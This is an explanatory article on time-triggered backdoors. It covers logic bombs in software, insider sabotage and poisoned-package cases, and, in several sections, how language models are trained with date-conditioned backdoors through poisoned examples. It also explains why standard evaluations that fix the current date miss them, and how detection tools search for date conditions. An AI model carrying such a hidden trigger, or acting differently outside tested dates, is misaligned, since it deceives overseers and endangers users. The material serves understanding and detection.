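# Time-triggered and date-conditioned backdoors in software and machine learning systems

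## What a time-triggered backdoor is

A time-triggered backdoor is harmful behaviour planted in a computer system and hidden until a date or time condition is met. Until then the system works as its users expect, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the backdoor. Virus writers and disgruntled programmers have put such conditions into software since the 1980s. In the 2020s, researchers began training language models to behave in a similar way. These models answer normally for most dates but misbehave when their input gives a certain year.

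### Logic bombs, triggers and payloads

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security. A logic bomb is code that stays inactive until a chosen condition holds and then does harm. A time bomb is a logic bomb whose condition is a date, a time or an elapsed interval. The condition is the trigger, and the harmful behaviour it switches on is the payload. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gave both terms a single definition, and *CWE-511*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, still keeps them under one heading. The narrower term is useful because a date arrives without anyone doing anything, unlike most other conditions.

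A harmless program shows the structure:

```
if today is before 1 January 2030:
    print "Good morning"
else:
    print "Good morning, and welcome to the 2030s"
```

This program would be a time bomb if its last line deleted files. Every run before 2030 prints the same greeting. The second message is in the file, but those runs never reach it, so a tester who only watches the output has no reason to suspect that it exists. Someone who can read the code has a better chance of finding it. MITRE recommends running the program under test, recording which lines ran, and closely inspecting the ones that did not.

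An older, related idea is the trapdoor, hidden code that lets a person past security checks with a special input. Landwehr and colleagues gave the example of a cash machine whose programmer has added a second way to pass the PIN check, so that 9999 works with every card. Somebody has to type 9999, whereas a time bomb goes off without anyone entering anything, and its author may have left the company years before. Machine learning researchers use "backdoor", a synonym of "trapdoor", for something with features of both. A backdoored model behaves normally except when its input contains a trigger. As with a trapdoor, a special input activates it, but the result is a payload, as with a time bomb.

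### Forms of the time condition

The simple comparison in the greeting program is one of several forms that a delay can take.

- One exact day. The payload runs on that date only, so a machine that happens to be off escapes.
- Every day from a date onward, as in the greeting program. A machine that is off on the first day is merely late.
- A recurring date. The Jerusalem virus of 1987 waited for any Friday the 13th, and GIAC, a security certification body, describes a virus that destroys the hard drive if the clock shows the first of any month. Broadcom, a software vendor, points out that business computing runs on billing cycles and month-end closings, so a bomb inside date-handling code is certain to get its turn.
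- An elapsed interval, such as ninety days after installation.
- A count of uses. MITRE lists counters among the typical triggers, next to system dates and random number generators.
- An outside event. Broadcom's examples include a bomb that lies dormant until the number of employees on the payroll file reaches a set figure.

Strictly speaking, a bomb triggered by a count or an event is a logic bomb but not a time bomb. Saboteurs use these triggers for the same reason they use times, to put a delay between planting the bomb and the harm it does. The trigger can also be an event that fails to happen. Broadcom describes a bomb that stays inactive only as long as its designer keeps submitting a certain transaction. Once the designer has left the company, the transactions stop and the payload runs. TechTarget's dictionary entry *logic bomb* calls this a negative condition.

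The forms also differ in what the system must store. A check for an exact or recurring date needs only the current date, while an interval needs a stored starting point and a count needs a stored total. A trigger that depends on stored history, and not on the current input alone, is a stateful trigger. Language models ordinarily carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a stateful trigger that spans conversations needs other software to store the history and feed it back to the model.

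### How programs and models get the date

A conventional program gets the time from the operating system, which keeps it using the machine's internal clock. Most computers also periodically correct that clock against a network time server, which a program can query directly. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, notes that a time bomb has to keep checking the clock to go off unaided. An analyst can look for this check, though many harmless programs read the clock too. A tester can also set the clock forward and watch what happens, at least when the program relies on the local clock.

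A language model uses a fixed set of numbers to predict what comes next in a text, and nothing in that calculation measures time. Any date it uses must therefore come from its training or from its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. The context includes the system message, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's words.

The system message often contains a date that the user didn't put there. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined the chat templates of recent open models. A chat template is code shipped with a model that arranges messages into the model's input. Many templates, including ones from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI, insert a date, almost always the current date taken from the host computer's clock when the request is made. The templates for IBM's Granite and Mistral's model do this only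 when the caller supplies no system message. Commercial services can also add the date on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could give the current date even though it didn't appear in the part of the prompt they controlled.

A model that can run commands or search the web, called an agent, may also get the date from a tool result, such as a command's output, a file's timestamp or a news page. Without one, the model may infer the date from clues in the text, such as a mention of a recent election or a software version. Some clues barely narrow the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses test prompts that give a month and a weekday and then ask for the year. Every month includes every weekday, so the prompt cannot determine the year, and the model has to rely on what it learned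 in training.

The date reaches the model as text, so it can be false. A user can write any year into a message, and a misconfigured host clock supplies the wrong date. Zahran and colleagues tested 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which such a clock can send, and found that they affected accuracy about as much as random dates did.

This lets testers try a model under other dates by editing just one line, but they seldom do. Zahran and colleagues audited eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. If the template reads the clock, an evaluation run in 2026 therefore tests the model under 2026 dates and would not trigger a backdoor set for 2028.

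### How a model acquires a backdoor

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, rather than from "if" statements written by a programmer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker changes the training set so that it contains poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload. A network trained on enough poisoned examples alongside normal ones learns to perform the normal task and to produce the payload when the trigger appears.

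Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early demonstration of backdoors in image classifiers. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it scores well on test images the customer has kept back. In their first experiment, they copied some images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained an ordinary network on the enlarged set. That corner is dark in all the clean images, so no normal digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

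They tried to make the model mislabel each digit as every other digit, which gave 90 combinations. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked images did not get the label the attacker wanted. The customer would not have found the backdoor by testing, because the test images don't contain the bright pixel. The attack still worked when poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training data.

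A second experiment used photographs of American street signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. For each of three sticker designs, the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Some of the backdoor's effect remained after retraining. After the researchers retrained the upper layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean images but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

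Backdoors in text models work the same way, with words in place of the sticker. A date-conditioned backdoor is triggered by the date or year stated in the model's context. To train one, a researcher can make two copies of an ordinary conversation, put an early year in one and the trigger year in the other, and add the payload only to the second. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the training data for *SilentCall* this way. The copies differ only in the year and the payload, so the model can use only the year to predict when the payload should appear.

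A model's trigger condition is less clearly defined than a line of code. The greeting program compares two dates, so a reader can work out from the code what it will do on any day. A model learns its condition from training examples. If the examples show only one trigger year, they don't settle what the model will do the year after, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### The date-conditioned case as a function

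Gu and colleagues described a trigger as a function that takes an input and returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. For the date-conditioned case it helps to split the input in two. Let x be the request and d the date in the context, and write f(x, d) for the response of the suspect model. Let g(x, d) be the response of a clean model, one with the same training minus the poisoned examples. If T is the set of trigger dates, then a date-conditioned backdoor means:

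- f(x, d) ≈ g(x, d) for every d outside T
- f(x, d) contains the payload for d inside T

Each form of time condition gives T a different shape: a single point, every time after a point, or evenly spaced points. The shape determines how hard T is to hit with a test. If T is one day in a year, a test on a random day of that year has a 1 in 365 chance of hitting it. If T is every day from some date onward, one test with a date far enough in the future may be enough, provided the model treats distant years like the ones in its poisoned examples. A tester who knows nothing about T can run a date sweep, which repeats the same input under many dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with dates from 1 January to 31 December 2024, although they were studying the reliability of benchmarks rather than backdoors.

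This section uses ≈ rather than = because clean models also change with the date. Across six models and four benchmarks, Zahran and colleagues found that swapping one date in 2024–2026 for another switched a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the best and worst dates of the year for nine models and found gaps of up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics problems.

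This variation looks like noise. In multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. A backdoor should produce one particular behaviour across many requests whenever d falls in T. A change in f(x, d) between two dates is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own. Comparing f with a clean g at the same date is more informative, but testers often don't have a clean g.

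### Three rates

Three rates describe how well a backdoor or a detector works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The off-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. The table calculates these rates using figures from Pallakonda and colleagues, whose payload is a harmful tool call, a command that the model issues to other software. The first two rows give the counts for one of their poisoned models. The third applies the false alarm rate of one of their detectors to 10,000 harmless calls.

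| Rate | Items tested | Hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1,000 requests under the trigger year | 997 show the payload | 99.7% |
| Off-trigger rate | the same 1,000 requests under earlier years | 6 show the payload | 0.6% |
| False alarm rate | 10,000 harmless tool calls | 173 set off the detector | 1.73% |

The second and third rates are easy to confuse, and Pallakonda and colleagues call both of them the "false positive rate". The off-trigger rate describes the model, and a high one is bad for the attacker because each stray payload could expose the backdoor before the date arrives. The false alarm rate describes the detector, and a high one is worse for the defender the rarer real attacks are. If one harmful call is hidden among 10,000 harmless ones and the detector catches it, someone must still look through 174 alarms to find it.

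An off-trigger rate of zero also doesn't prove that a model is clean. A tester who has only tested dates outside T will measure zero for both a clean model and one with a well-made backdoor.

### Expiry dates and date bugs

Much legitimate software also compares the current date with a stored one. Trial versions stop working after a set period, and pre-release software often has a built-in expiry date, which its makers may also call a time bomb. TechTarget distinguishes trial software from malicious code on the grounds that users know what will happen when the trial ends, and that the only effect is to shut off access. Easter eggs, which are jokes hidden in software, are undisclosed but harmless. *Logic/time bomb*, an entry in the archived wiki of the security foundation OWASP, distinguishes them from logic bombs by their lack of malice.

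Malice is hard to establish from code. Landwehr and colleagues remarked that "malicious code" is shorthand for code that a person with malicious intent introduced. An analyst can find the date check and work out its effect, but has to rely on contracts, emails or a court's findings to establish whether the author told users about it and what the author wanted.

Some date-dependent failures are unintended. A program that calculates "the same day next year" by adding one to the year can run correctly for years and then crash on 29 February, because the next year has no 29 February. To someone who sees only the program's behavior, this bug resembles a time bomb with a recurring date.

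Language models can also fail on particular dates by accident. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most disrupted six ordinary models with no planted backdoors. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found a date in the year 3846 that cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 36.5 points. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, a date in 1963 cut accuracy on an instruction-following test by 20.8 points. They traced the losses in both Llama models mostly to refusals to answer. A date sweep would detect such a drop, but the tester would still have to find out whether someone had planted it.

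## Case records of viruses, sabotage and poisoned packages

The best-documented time bombs are those that led to court cases, where prosecutors had to show when the code was planted, what it did and what its author wanted. Viruses are less well documented, since many of their authors remain unknown. Most of the evidence on recent poisoned packages comes from the security companies that found them.

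### Viruses

The Jerusalem virus deleted any program that a user ran on a Friday the 13th, except in 1987. It was already circulating that autumn, and the exception kept it from triggering on Friday 13 November. The first possible trigger date was 13 May 1988, which gave it several more months to spread. But the virus's author, who remains unknown, had left a bug that made it reinfect the same program files until they grew too large to fit in memory. Staff at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem noticed the growing files in 1987, and programmers there wrote a removal tool well before May.

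Michelangelo, a virus of the early 1990s, activated on 6 March of any year, overwriting critical data on the disk and making the disk unusable. It spread on floppy disks by copying itself into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Nobody has identified its author.

Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* compares the forecasts for 6 March 1992 with the outcome. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, estimated that the virus could have infected up to 5 million computers. A few thousand infections came to light. The publicity may explain part of the gap, because shops sold out of antivirus software beforehand and some buyers must have removed the virus in time. But later research found other viruses far more often than Michelangelo, so the estimate was probably much too high from the start.

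Chen Ing-hau, a Taiwanese student, wrote the CIH virus in 1998. Its best-known version activated on 26 April, the anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, so it is also called the Chernobyl virus. It overwrote the start of the hard disk and, on some machines, also erased the chip holding the startup program, so the owner had to replace the chip or the whole circuit board. Many users learned that they had the virus only when their computers failed on 26 April 1999. Press reports estimated that it damaged hundreds of thousands of machines, with South Korea and Turkey among the worst-hit countries, but these estimates were not based on systematic counts.

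In 2013 a targeted attack ended with a time bomb. Intruders placed malware on computers at three or more South Korean banks and two media companies and set it to start at 2 p.m. on 20 March. It wiped the computers' hard drives simultaneously and destroyed the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. It also had a component for wiping Linux machines. Users discovered the malware when their screens went blank. South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

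### Insiders

An insider can plant malicious code without using a virus, because the job already provides access. In February 2002 Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, received a $32,500 bonus instead of the $50,000 he had expected, and he resigned on the 22nd. At 9:30 a.m. on 4 March, code on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers began deleting files. Brokers at 400 offices saw vital files disappear, NZ Herald reported, and the company's technical staff traced the deletions to a logic bomb. The company then brought in 200 specialists from IBM.

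The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006), put the cost of assessing and repairing the damage at more than $3 million. Press accounts differ on the scale. InformationWeek, in *Closing Arguments To Begin In Trial Of Former UBS Sys Admin*, reported that nearly 2,000 servers were affected and that some branches lost up to three weeks of business. The government's lower count is safer to use because it rests on evidence from a trial that ended in conviction. The jury found Duronio guilty of computer fraud and securities fraud and acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud.

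He needed a particular date because of the securities fraud. He spent about $21,762 on 318 put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002). The options all expired on 15 March, so the bomb had to go off after he had bought them and early enough for the price to drop before they lapsed. He placed his last trade on Friday 1 March, and the bomb went off the following Monday. The share price held steady and he lost all the money.

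The bonus only partly explains the sabotage. Prosecutors said he had started on the code the previous November. According to InformationWeek's *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial*, they also said it was already on the servers when he learned for certain what he would be paid. His disappointment can explain why he left the bomb in place, but not why he began to build it, unless he already expected bad news. He had complained about his pay before.

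Duronio's lawyer argued that nobody could tell who had planted the code. He pointed out at the trial that all the administrators with full control of the system shared one password and that the logs did not show which of them had typed a command, Network Computing reported. The government's expert, who had spent more than three years examining backup tapes, logs and source code, called the firm's security strong. Investigators also linked the bomb's creation to Duronio's home computer, and agents found a printout of part of the code on a dresser in his bedroom, according to InformationWeek's *Defense Hammers At Investigator In UBS Computer Sabotage Trial*. SANS, in *Information Ordnance Logic Bombs Forensics and the Tragical History of Roger Duronio*, called his bet against the shares the "real smoking gun".

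An earlier case cost the victim more. Timothy Lloyd was a network programmer at the manufacturer Omega Engineering, which dismissed him in July 1996. According to the indictment announced by the U.S. Department of Justice (1998), a logic bomb permanently deleted all of the company's sophisticated software programs on 30 July, including those that ran its manufacturing machines. Computerworld New Zealand's *Judge sets aside network sabotage verdict* (2000) reports losses of more than $10 million and 80 eventual layoffs. A jury convicted Lloyd in May 2000. The judge set the verdict aside that July after a juror raised a concern with the court, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2001.

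A bomb can also damage records without wiping the whole system. Shea, a technology manager at the San Jose debt collector Bay Area Credit Services, planted code that deleted and altered financial records. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Federal Jury Convicts Former Technology Manager Of Computer Hacking Offense* (2005) that the code affected more than 50,000 debtors' accounts before the company stopped it. According to trial testimony, the loss was over $100,000.

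The mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who maintained its servers, on 24 October 2008. That same day he sent out a script that would have spread through a network of almost 5,000 servers on 31 January 2009 and destroyed all their data. A senior engineer found it inside a routine program on 29 October, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010). Makwana had put about a page of blank lines between the end of the legitimate script and the start of his own, so anyone who stopped reading at the blank space would have missed it. In an affidavit quoted by Network Computing, an FBI agent stated that the engineer found the script by accident. Fannie Mae's engineers expected that it would have cost millions of dollars and possibly closed the company for a week.

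Yung-Hsun Lin's bomb failed because of his own mistake. Lin was an administrator at Medco Health Solutions, which managed prescription benefits. In autumn 2003 he expected to lose his job in a round of layoffs. Prosecutors set out the dates in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin*:

- On 3 October 2003 he inserted code that would delete almost everything on about 70 servers on 23 April 2004, his birthday.
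- On 6 October Medco laid off four administrators. Lin was not one of them, but he left the code in place and edited it in November.
- On 23 April 2004 the trigger worked, but an error in the code stopped the payload.
- In September 2004 he corrected the error and moved the date to 23 April 2005.
- On about 1 January 2005 another administrator, who was investigating a system error, found the code, and Medco's security staff disabled it.

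One database on those servers held patients' drug interactions, which pharmacists checked before dispensing medicine. A successful bomb could therefore have harmed patients as well as the company. The Register reported in *Sysadmin jailed for 30 months over failed logic bomb* (2008) that Lin pleaded guilty and that the court also ordered him to pay $81,200 in compensation.

A case at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell involved a much longer delay. In February 2000 a grand jury indicted Tony Xiaotong Yu, who had worked there as a programmer and securities trader. Prosecutors accused him of planting a logic bomb in 1996 that was set to trigger on 20 July 2000. Other programmers at the bank found it before that date and allegedly took several months to remove it and clean up. This case carries less weight than those that ended in a conviction or guilty plea, because an indictment is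 only an accusation.

### Vendors and packages

A supplier can plant a time bomb in a product that the customer installs willingly. David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens, wrote spreadsheets for the company that malfunctioned after a certain time, and Siemens then paid him to repair them. This happened several times over about two years, and Siemens took the malfunctions for ordinary faults. The scheme ended when Siemens needed a repair while Tinley was out of town and he had to hand over the password to the code. He pleaded guilty in July 2019.

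A similar accusation is in dispute in Poland. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych, an independent repair firm, serviced trains built by Newag and then could not restart some of them. It hired the hacker group Dragon Sector to examine the control software. In 2023 the firm and the group said that the software contained code for disabling trains that other companies repaired, including a check for whether the train was at a workshop that Newag had not approved.

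Dragon Sector also described a date condition in one train that made the computer report a faulty compressor when the compressor was sound. The false reports were apparently meant to start on 21 November 2021, but the code checked the day, month and year separately, requiring a day of at least 21, a month of at least 11 and a year of at least 2021. The condition therefore holds only on 21–30 November and 21–31 December of each year from 2021. By the group's account, the false fault appeared in November 2022.

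Newag denies the allegations and has called them part of a campaign by its competitors.

Time bombs can also reach many companies at once through shared packages, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes a set that the security company Socket found on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. A user called shanhai666 had published twelve packages there in 2023 and 2024. Three were harmless. The other nine worked as described but also contained about 20 lines of malicious code among thousands of useful ones. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. Pandya noted Chinese-language comments in the code, but these are weak evidence of who wrote it.

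Most of the nine packages handle databases. Each time a program sends a query through one of them, the package compares the current date with a stored one. The stored date is 8 August 2027 for one SQL Server package, and 29 November 2028 for another SQL Server package and those for PostgreSQL and SQLite. After that date, every query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program.

The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, imitates the name of a legitimate library for communicating with Siemens controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. It starts shutting programs down at once, again with a 20% chance per operation, and stops on 6 June 2028, so T in the earlier definition is every date before a point rather than every date after one. A second payload begins 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts. It makes 80% of the commands that should change something on the controller do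 nothing, while the program carries on as if they had worked. A machine may then miss a new setting, or a safety system may fail to engage.

Pandya argued that the random element would make the crashes look like ordinary bugs, which is plausible for a program that seldom uses its database but not for a busy one. With a 20% chance per query, a crash comes after five queries on average, and Pandya estimated that a shop handling 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds. If a shop's software had run well for years and then began crashing every few seconds on 8 August 2027, its operators would investigate immediately.

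The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total, but downloads don't measure the number of victims, since one developer can download a package many times and never use it in a finished product. The packages were still available when Socket published its findings in November 2025. SC Media later reported their removal in *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*.

### Why attackers choose a date

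Few of these attackers explained their choice, so most accounts of their reasons are inferences from what the delay achieved.

A delay gives malware time to spread. If Michelangelo had overwritten each disk on the day it arrived, it would have destroyed the machines it needed to copy itself. Jerusalem's exception for 1987 is hard to explain otherwise. Pandya gives the same reason for the distant dates in the NuGet packages, which let the attacker reach more users before the first crash led anyone to investigate. Insiders need a delay less, since Duronio and Lin could already reach the machines they wanted to damage.

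A delay makes the link between an insider and the damage less obvious. Duronio had been gone for ten days when his bomb went off, and Makwana would have been gone for more than three months. Davis Lu, a programmer at the manufacturer Eaton, instead planted code that locked out other users if his own account was no longer active. It went off on 9 September 2019, the day his employment ended, and affected thousands of staff. Such a trigger makes the person whose account has just closed an obvious suspect. Lu had also named the code IsDLEnabledinAD, which Bitdefender reads as an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts.

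A date trigger can fire after the grievance behind it has gone. The Register reported that Lin set his bomb to go off after he expected to have left. He still had his job when the date arrived. Lu's condition would not have been met while he was employed.

Distance did not prevent convictions either. Duronio and Makwana left traces on their own computers and in company logs, and a recent dismissal or an angry resignation gave investigators an obvious place to start. Pandya expects the NuGet delays to make tracing harder. By 2027 or 2028, he argues, the developers who installed the packages will often have changed jobs, making it nearly impossible for a company to determine who introduced the code and when. His claim is too strong for the many software teams that keep a dated history of every change, including package changes. It is more convincing for a factory that received a finished program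 from a contractor and has no such history.

A date can also make many machines fail together. Each computer checks its own clock, so the attacker doesn't have to send a command at the critical moment, and defenders have no command to block. In South Korea, several organisations lost their machines at the same time. At UBS, the deletions began when stock exchange trading opened, according to SANS. When failures are spread over weeks, the owners of the remaining machines can take warning from the first one. When machines fail simultaneously, the owners get no such warning, and the people who do repairs are overloaded.

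Shorter delays help malicious code get through a trial period. A technician who installs Sharp7Extend and tries a few commands in the first half hour may see a crash, but otherwise the commands will reach the controller. Writes start failing later, when the test may be over.

A trigger date is a poor guide to motive. Lin did choose his own birthday, but the Michelangelo virus got its name only because someone noticed that its trigger date matched the artist's birthday, and nothing in its code refers to him. One of the NuGet dates is stored to the millisecond, so its author may have taken a clock reading and added some years. Duronio's options are the best evidence in these cases that an attacker needed a date within a certain few days.

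A fixed date has drawbacks for the attacker too. Once someone discovers it, potential victims can prepare. In 1992, PC owners could avoid Michelangelo's payload by leaving their machines off on 6 March. The attacker also has little chance to test the bomb in place. Lin learned of his error only when the date passed and nothing happened, and he could correct it only because he still worked at Medco. Makwana had lost his access and could not have repaired a faulty script.

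### What is missing from the record

These cases are on record because the bomb went off or someone found it first. The table shows the intended delay for each of the main insider and package bombs, measured from the date it was planted where that date is available.

| Case | Intended wait | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| UBS PaineWebber | At most four months | It went off |
| Omega Engineering | About three weeks after the dismissal | It went off |
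| Fannie Mae | 99 days | An engineer found it by accident after 5 days |
| Medco, first date | 203 days | It failed, and nobody else noticed |
| Medco, second date | 213 days | An administrator found it while investigating a system error |
| Deutsche Morgan Grenfell (alleged) | About four years | Other programmers found it |
| NuGet database packages | At least two and a half years | A security company found them |

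The logic bombs that went off had short delays, and those with delays of several years are on record only because someone found them before they went off. This pattern would appear even if long delays were as common as short ones. Suppose saboteurs planted 100 bombs in January 2024 with a delay of one month and another 100 with a delay of ten years, and each year colleagues found 5% of the bombs that had not yet gone off. By January 2026, nearly all of the first group would be on record, but only about 10 of the second. Someone counting cases would conclude that saboteurs chose short delays about ten times as often as long ones.

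The early discoveries of time bombs at Fannie Mae and Medco were largely accidental. In *Insiders*, Schneier attributed the Fannie Mae discovery to what seemed to be pure luck, and SANS called the case the exception rather than the rule. If these two were found by chance, others were probably missed. Socket's discovery is different because the company scans public packages for suspicious code, but such scanning does not cover private scripts on companies' own servers. The bombs people find by reading code are also likely to be the badly hidden ones.

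Some logic bombs leave no case record. A company may replace the server before the date arrives, or the payload may contain an error, as Lin's did. Medco was unaware of Lin's bomb for more than eight months after it failed. Other bombs go off but look like ordinary faults, as Tinley's did for about two years. A company that does recognise sabotage may repair the damage quietly, leaving no court document.

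Court cases make time bombs look easier to trace than they may be, because they leave out saboteurs whose delay kept them hidden. Duronio's trades helped convict him, and investigators would have had less evidence against someone who planted the same code without betting on the result. The people who wrote the Jerusalem and Michelangelo viruses have not been identified in more than thirty years.

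For the same reason, we cannot use these cases to estimate what share of time bombs go off, how long the usual delay is or how often the person responsible is caught. They do show that people have planted working time bombs with delays from minutes to months, and have attempted delays of years. Removing the NuGet packages from the registry did not remove them from programs that already contained them, and any such program still in use on 8 August 2027 could start to crash that day.

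## Experiments on finding time conditions in programs

Few of the time bombs in the case records were found by people looking for them. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built tools to search for date conditions. Some run a program under a changed clock, some calculate which dates would trigger its hidden code, and some scan the code without running it. The first two methods help an analyst who has a piece of malware and wants to know when it will act. Scanning suits app store operators, who have to pick out a few harmful programs from a large number of harmless ones.

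### Running a program under changed time

Setting the clock forward and watching what a program does is the obvious test, but it can miss a time condition. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the Kama Sutra worm, which deletes files on the third day of every month but checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects a computer or the computer restarts. If an analyst infects a machine on 1 January and then speeds up the clock so that a year passes in an hour, the worm checks the date on 1 January and deletes nothing for the rest of the simulated year.

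Malware can also easily detect a very fast clock, and on a busy machine the worm may get no processor time during the brief moment that represents its trigger date. If something does happen, the analyst still doesn't know which condition caused it.

Crandall and colleagues instead changed the clock's speed only slightly, to find out where the infected system keeps the time. They ran the system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose clock the researcher controls, and proceeded as follows:

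1. Run the system in four stages of about eight seconds, each at a different clock speed, and count how often each memory location changes. In a test on Linux, the system's main tick counter changed 677 times in the slowest stage and 937 times in the fastest.
2. Keep the 100 locations whose counts follow the clock speed most closely.
3. Check that each of these is really a counter, meaning that every update adds or subtracts the same amount.
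4. Follow the values that programs read from these counters, and record every comparison that depends on them.

Steps 3 and 4 use symbolic execution, which treats a value as an unknown and tracks the formula the program builds from it. If a program adds 4 to the value t and then checks whether the result is greater than 55, the tool records the condition t + 4 > 55.

The changes in speed are needed because busy programs also update memory at regular intervals. While Kama Sutra was running on Windows, 202 other locations matched real time better than the group containing the two relevant timers. That group ranked first when the researchers compared the same counts with the altered clock.

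They then tried the tracing step on six worms whose date conditions were already public.

| Worm | Date condition | What the tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Attacks from the 20th of the month to the 28th | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacks from the 16th of any month, or on any day from September to December | The day only |
| Klez.A | Destroys files on the 13th of every other month | The day only |
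| MyParty.A | Spreads on 25–29 January 2002 | The days, but not the month |
| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd of each month | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts 23, 68 and 69 days after 29 October 2005 | Nothing useful |

The tool missed months because it followed values but not the number of times a loop ran. Computers store the time as a count from a starting date. To get the month, a program runs a loop that subtracts the length of January, then of February, and so on until too few days remain, and the number of times the loop ran gives the month. The tool also could not trace the way Visual Basic handles dates, and Kama Sutra and Sober.X were written in that language. From manual analysis, Crandall and colleagues concluded that a better version would find all of these conditions, but they did not build it. They also did part of the work by hand, including separating the worms' date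 comparisons from those of Windows.

To turn a recorded comparison such as "the day is at least 20" into calendar dates, the researchers worked backwards through Code Red's calculations, replacing each variable with the formula that had produced it until only the system timer was left. The result was a window of 20–28 February 2006. The window covers a single month because it describes one run of the program, so the analyst has to move the timer past it and repeat the procedure to find the next one.

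The simulated environment can also mislead the analyst. On an isolated test network, Code Red at first seemed to check the date only once, because it was waiting for a reply from a computer it had tried to infect and none could come. Once the researchers sent back refusals, the worm checked the date after every attempt.

A patent from the security company FireEye, *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic*, describes a system that intercepts a program's requests for the time and reports that much more time has passed than really has. The patent is not evidence of how well the design works. It should work better on malware that waits for a set interval than on malware that waits for a particular day, because a large jump forward can skip that day.

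### Solving for the date

A tester who changes the clock has to guess which dates to try. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool, MineSweeper, that instead calculates the date from the program's own checks. MineSweeper runs the program but replaces each clock reading with an unknown. Wherever the program branches on that unknown, the tool records the condition for each branch. A solver then finds values that satisfy each condition or shows that none exist.

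The email worm NetSky.C, which attacked on the morning of 26 February 2004, makes a good example. A harmless version of its date check needs three lines:

```
if day is not 26: stop
if month is not 2: stop
if year is 2004: print "hidden message"
```

Call the unknown day, month and year D, M and Y. The tool goes through the lines in order.

- At line 1, the program stops if D ≠ 26 and continues if D = 26. The solver finds values for both, so both paths are possible.
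- At line 2, the tool carries D = 26 forward. The program stops if D = 26 and M ≠ 2, and continues if D = 26 and M = 2.
- At line 3, the program prints the message if D = 26, M = 2 and Y = 2004. For any other year it ends without printing.

The solver returns 26 February 2004 for the path that prints the message. MineSweeper then reruns the program with that date, and the analyst sees what the hidden code does. Four paths cover every possible date, whereas trying each day in a twenty-year period would take about 7,300 runs.

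The condition for the last path also exactly describes T, the set of trigger dates. If line 3 read "if year is 2004 or later", the solver would still return only one example date, but the condition would cover every 26 February from 2004 onward. The tool can also discard paths that no date can satisfy. If a fourth line required the month to be March, the solver would find that path impossible because the month cannot be both 2 and 3.

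MineSweeper took 9 minutes on NetSky and 28 minutes on MyDoom, another email worm. For MyDoom it found two attack dates, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date when the worm stopped spreading, 12 February. The other two programs had triggers unrelated to time. A keylogger, which records what a user types, waited for a certain window title, and an attack tool waited for network commands. The analysis was fast because few instructions depend on the trigger. In all four programs, MineSweeper had to treat at most about 0.005% of instructions symbolically and could run the rest normally.

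NetSky and MyDoom were both packed, meaning their code was compressed to make it hard to read. MineSweeper could still analyze them because a packed program has to unpack itself to run.

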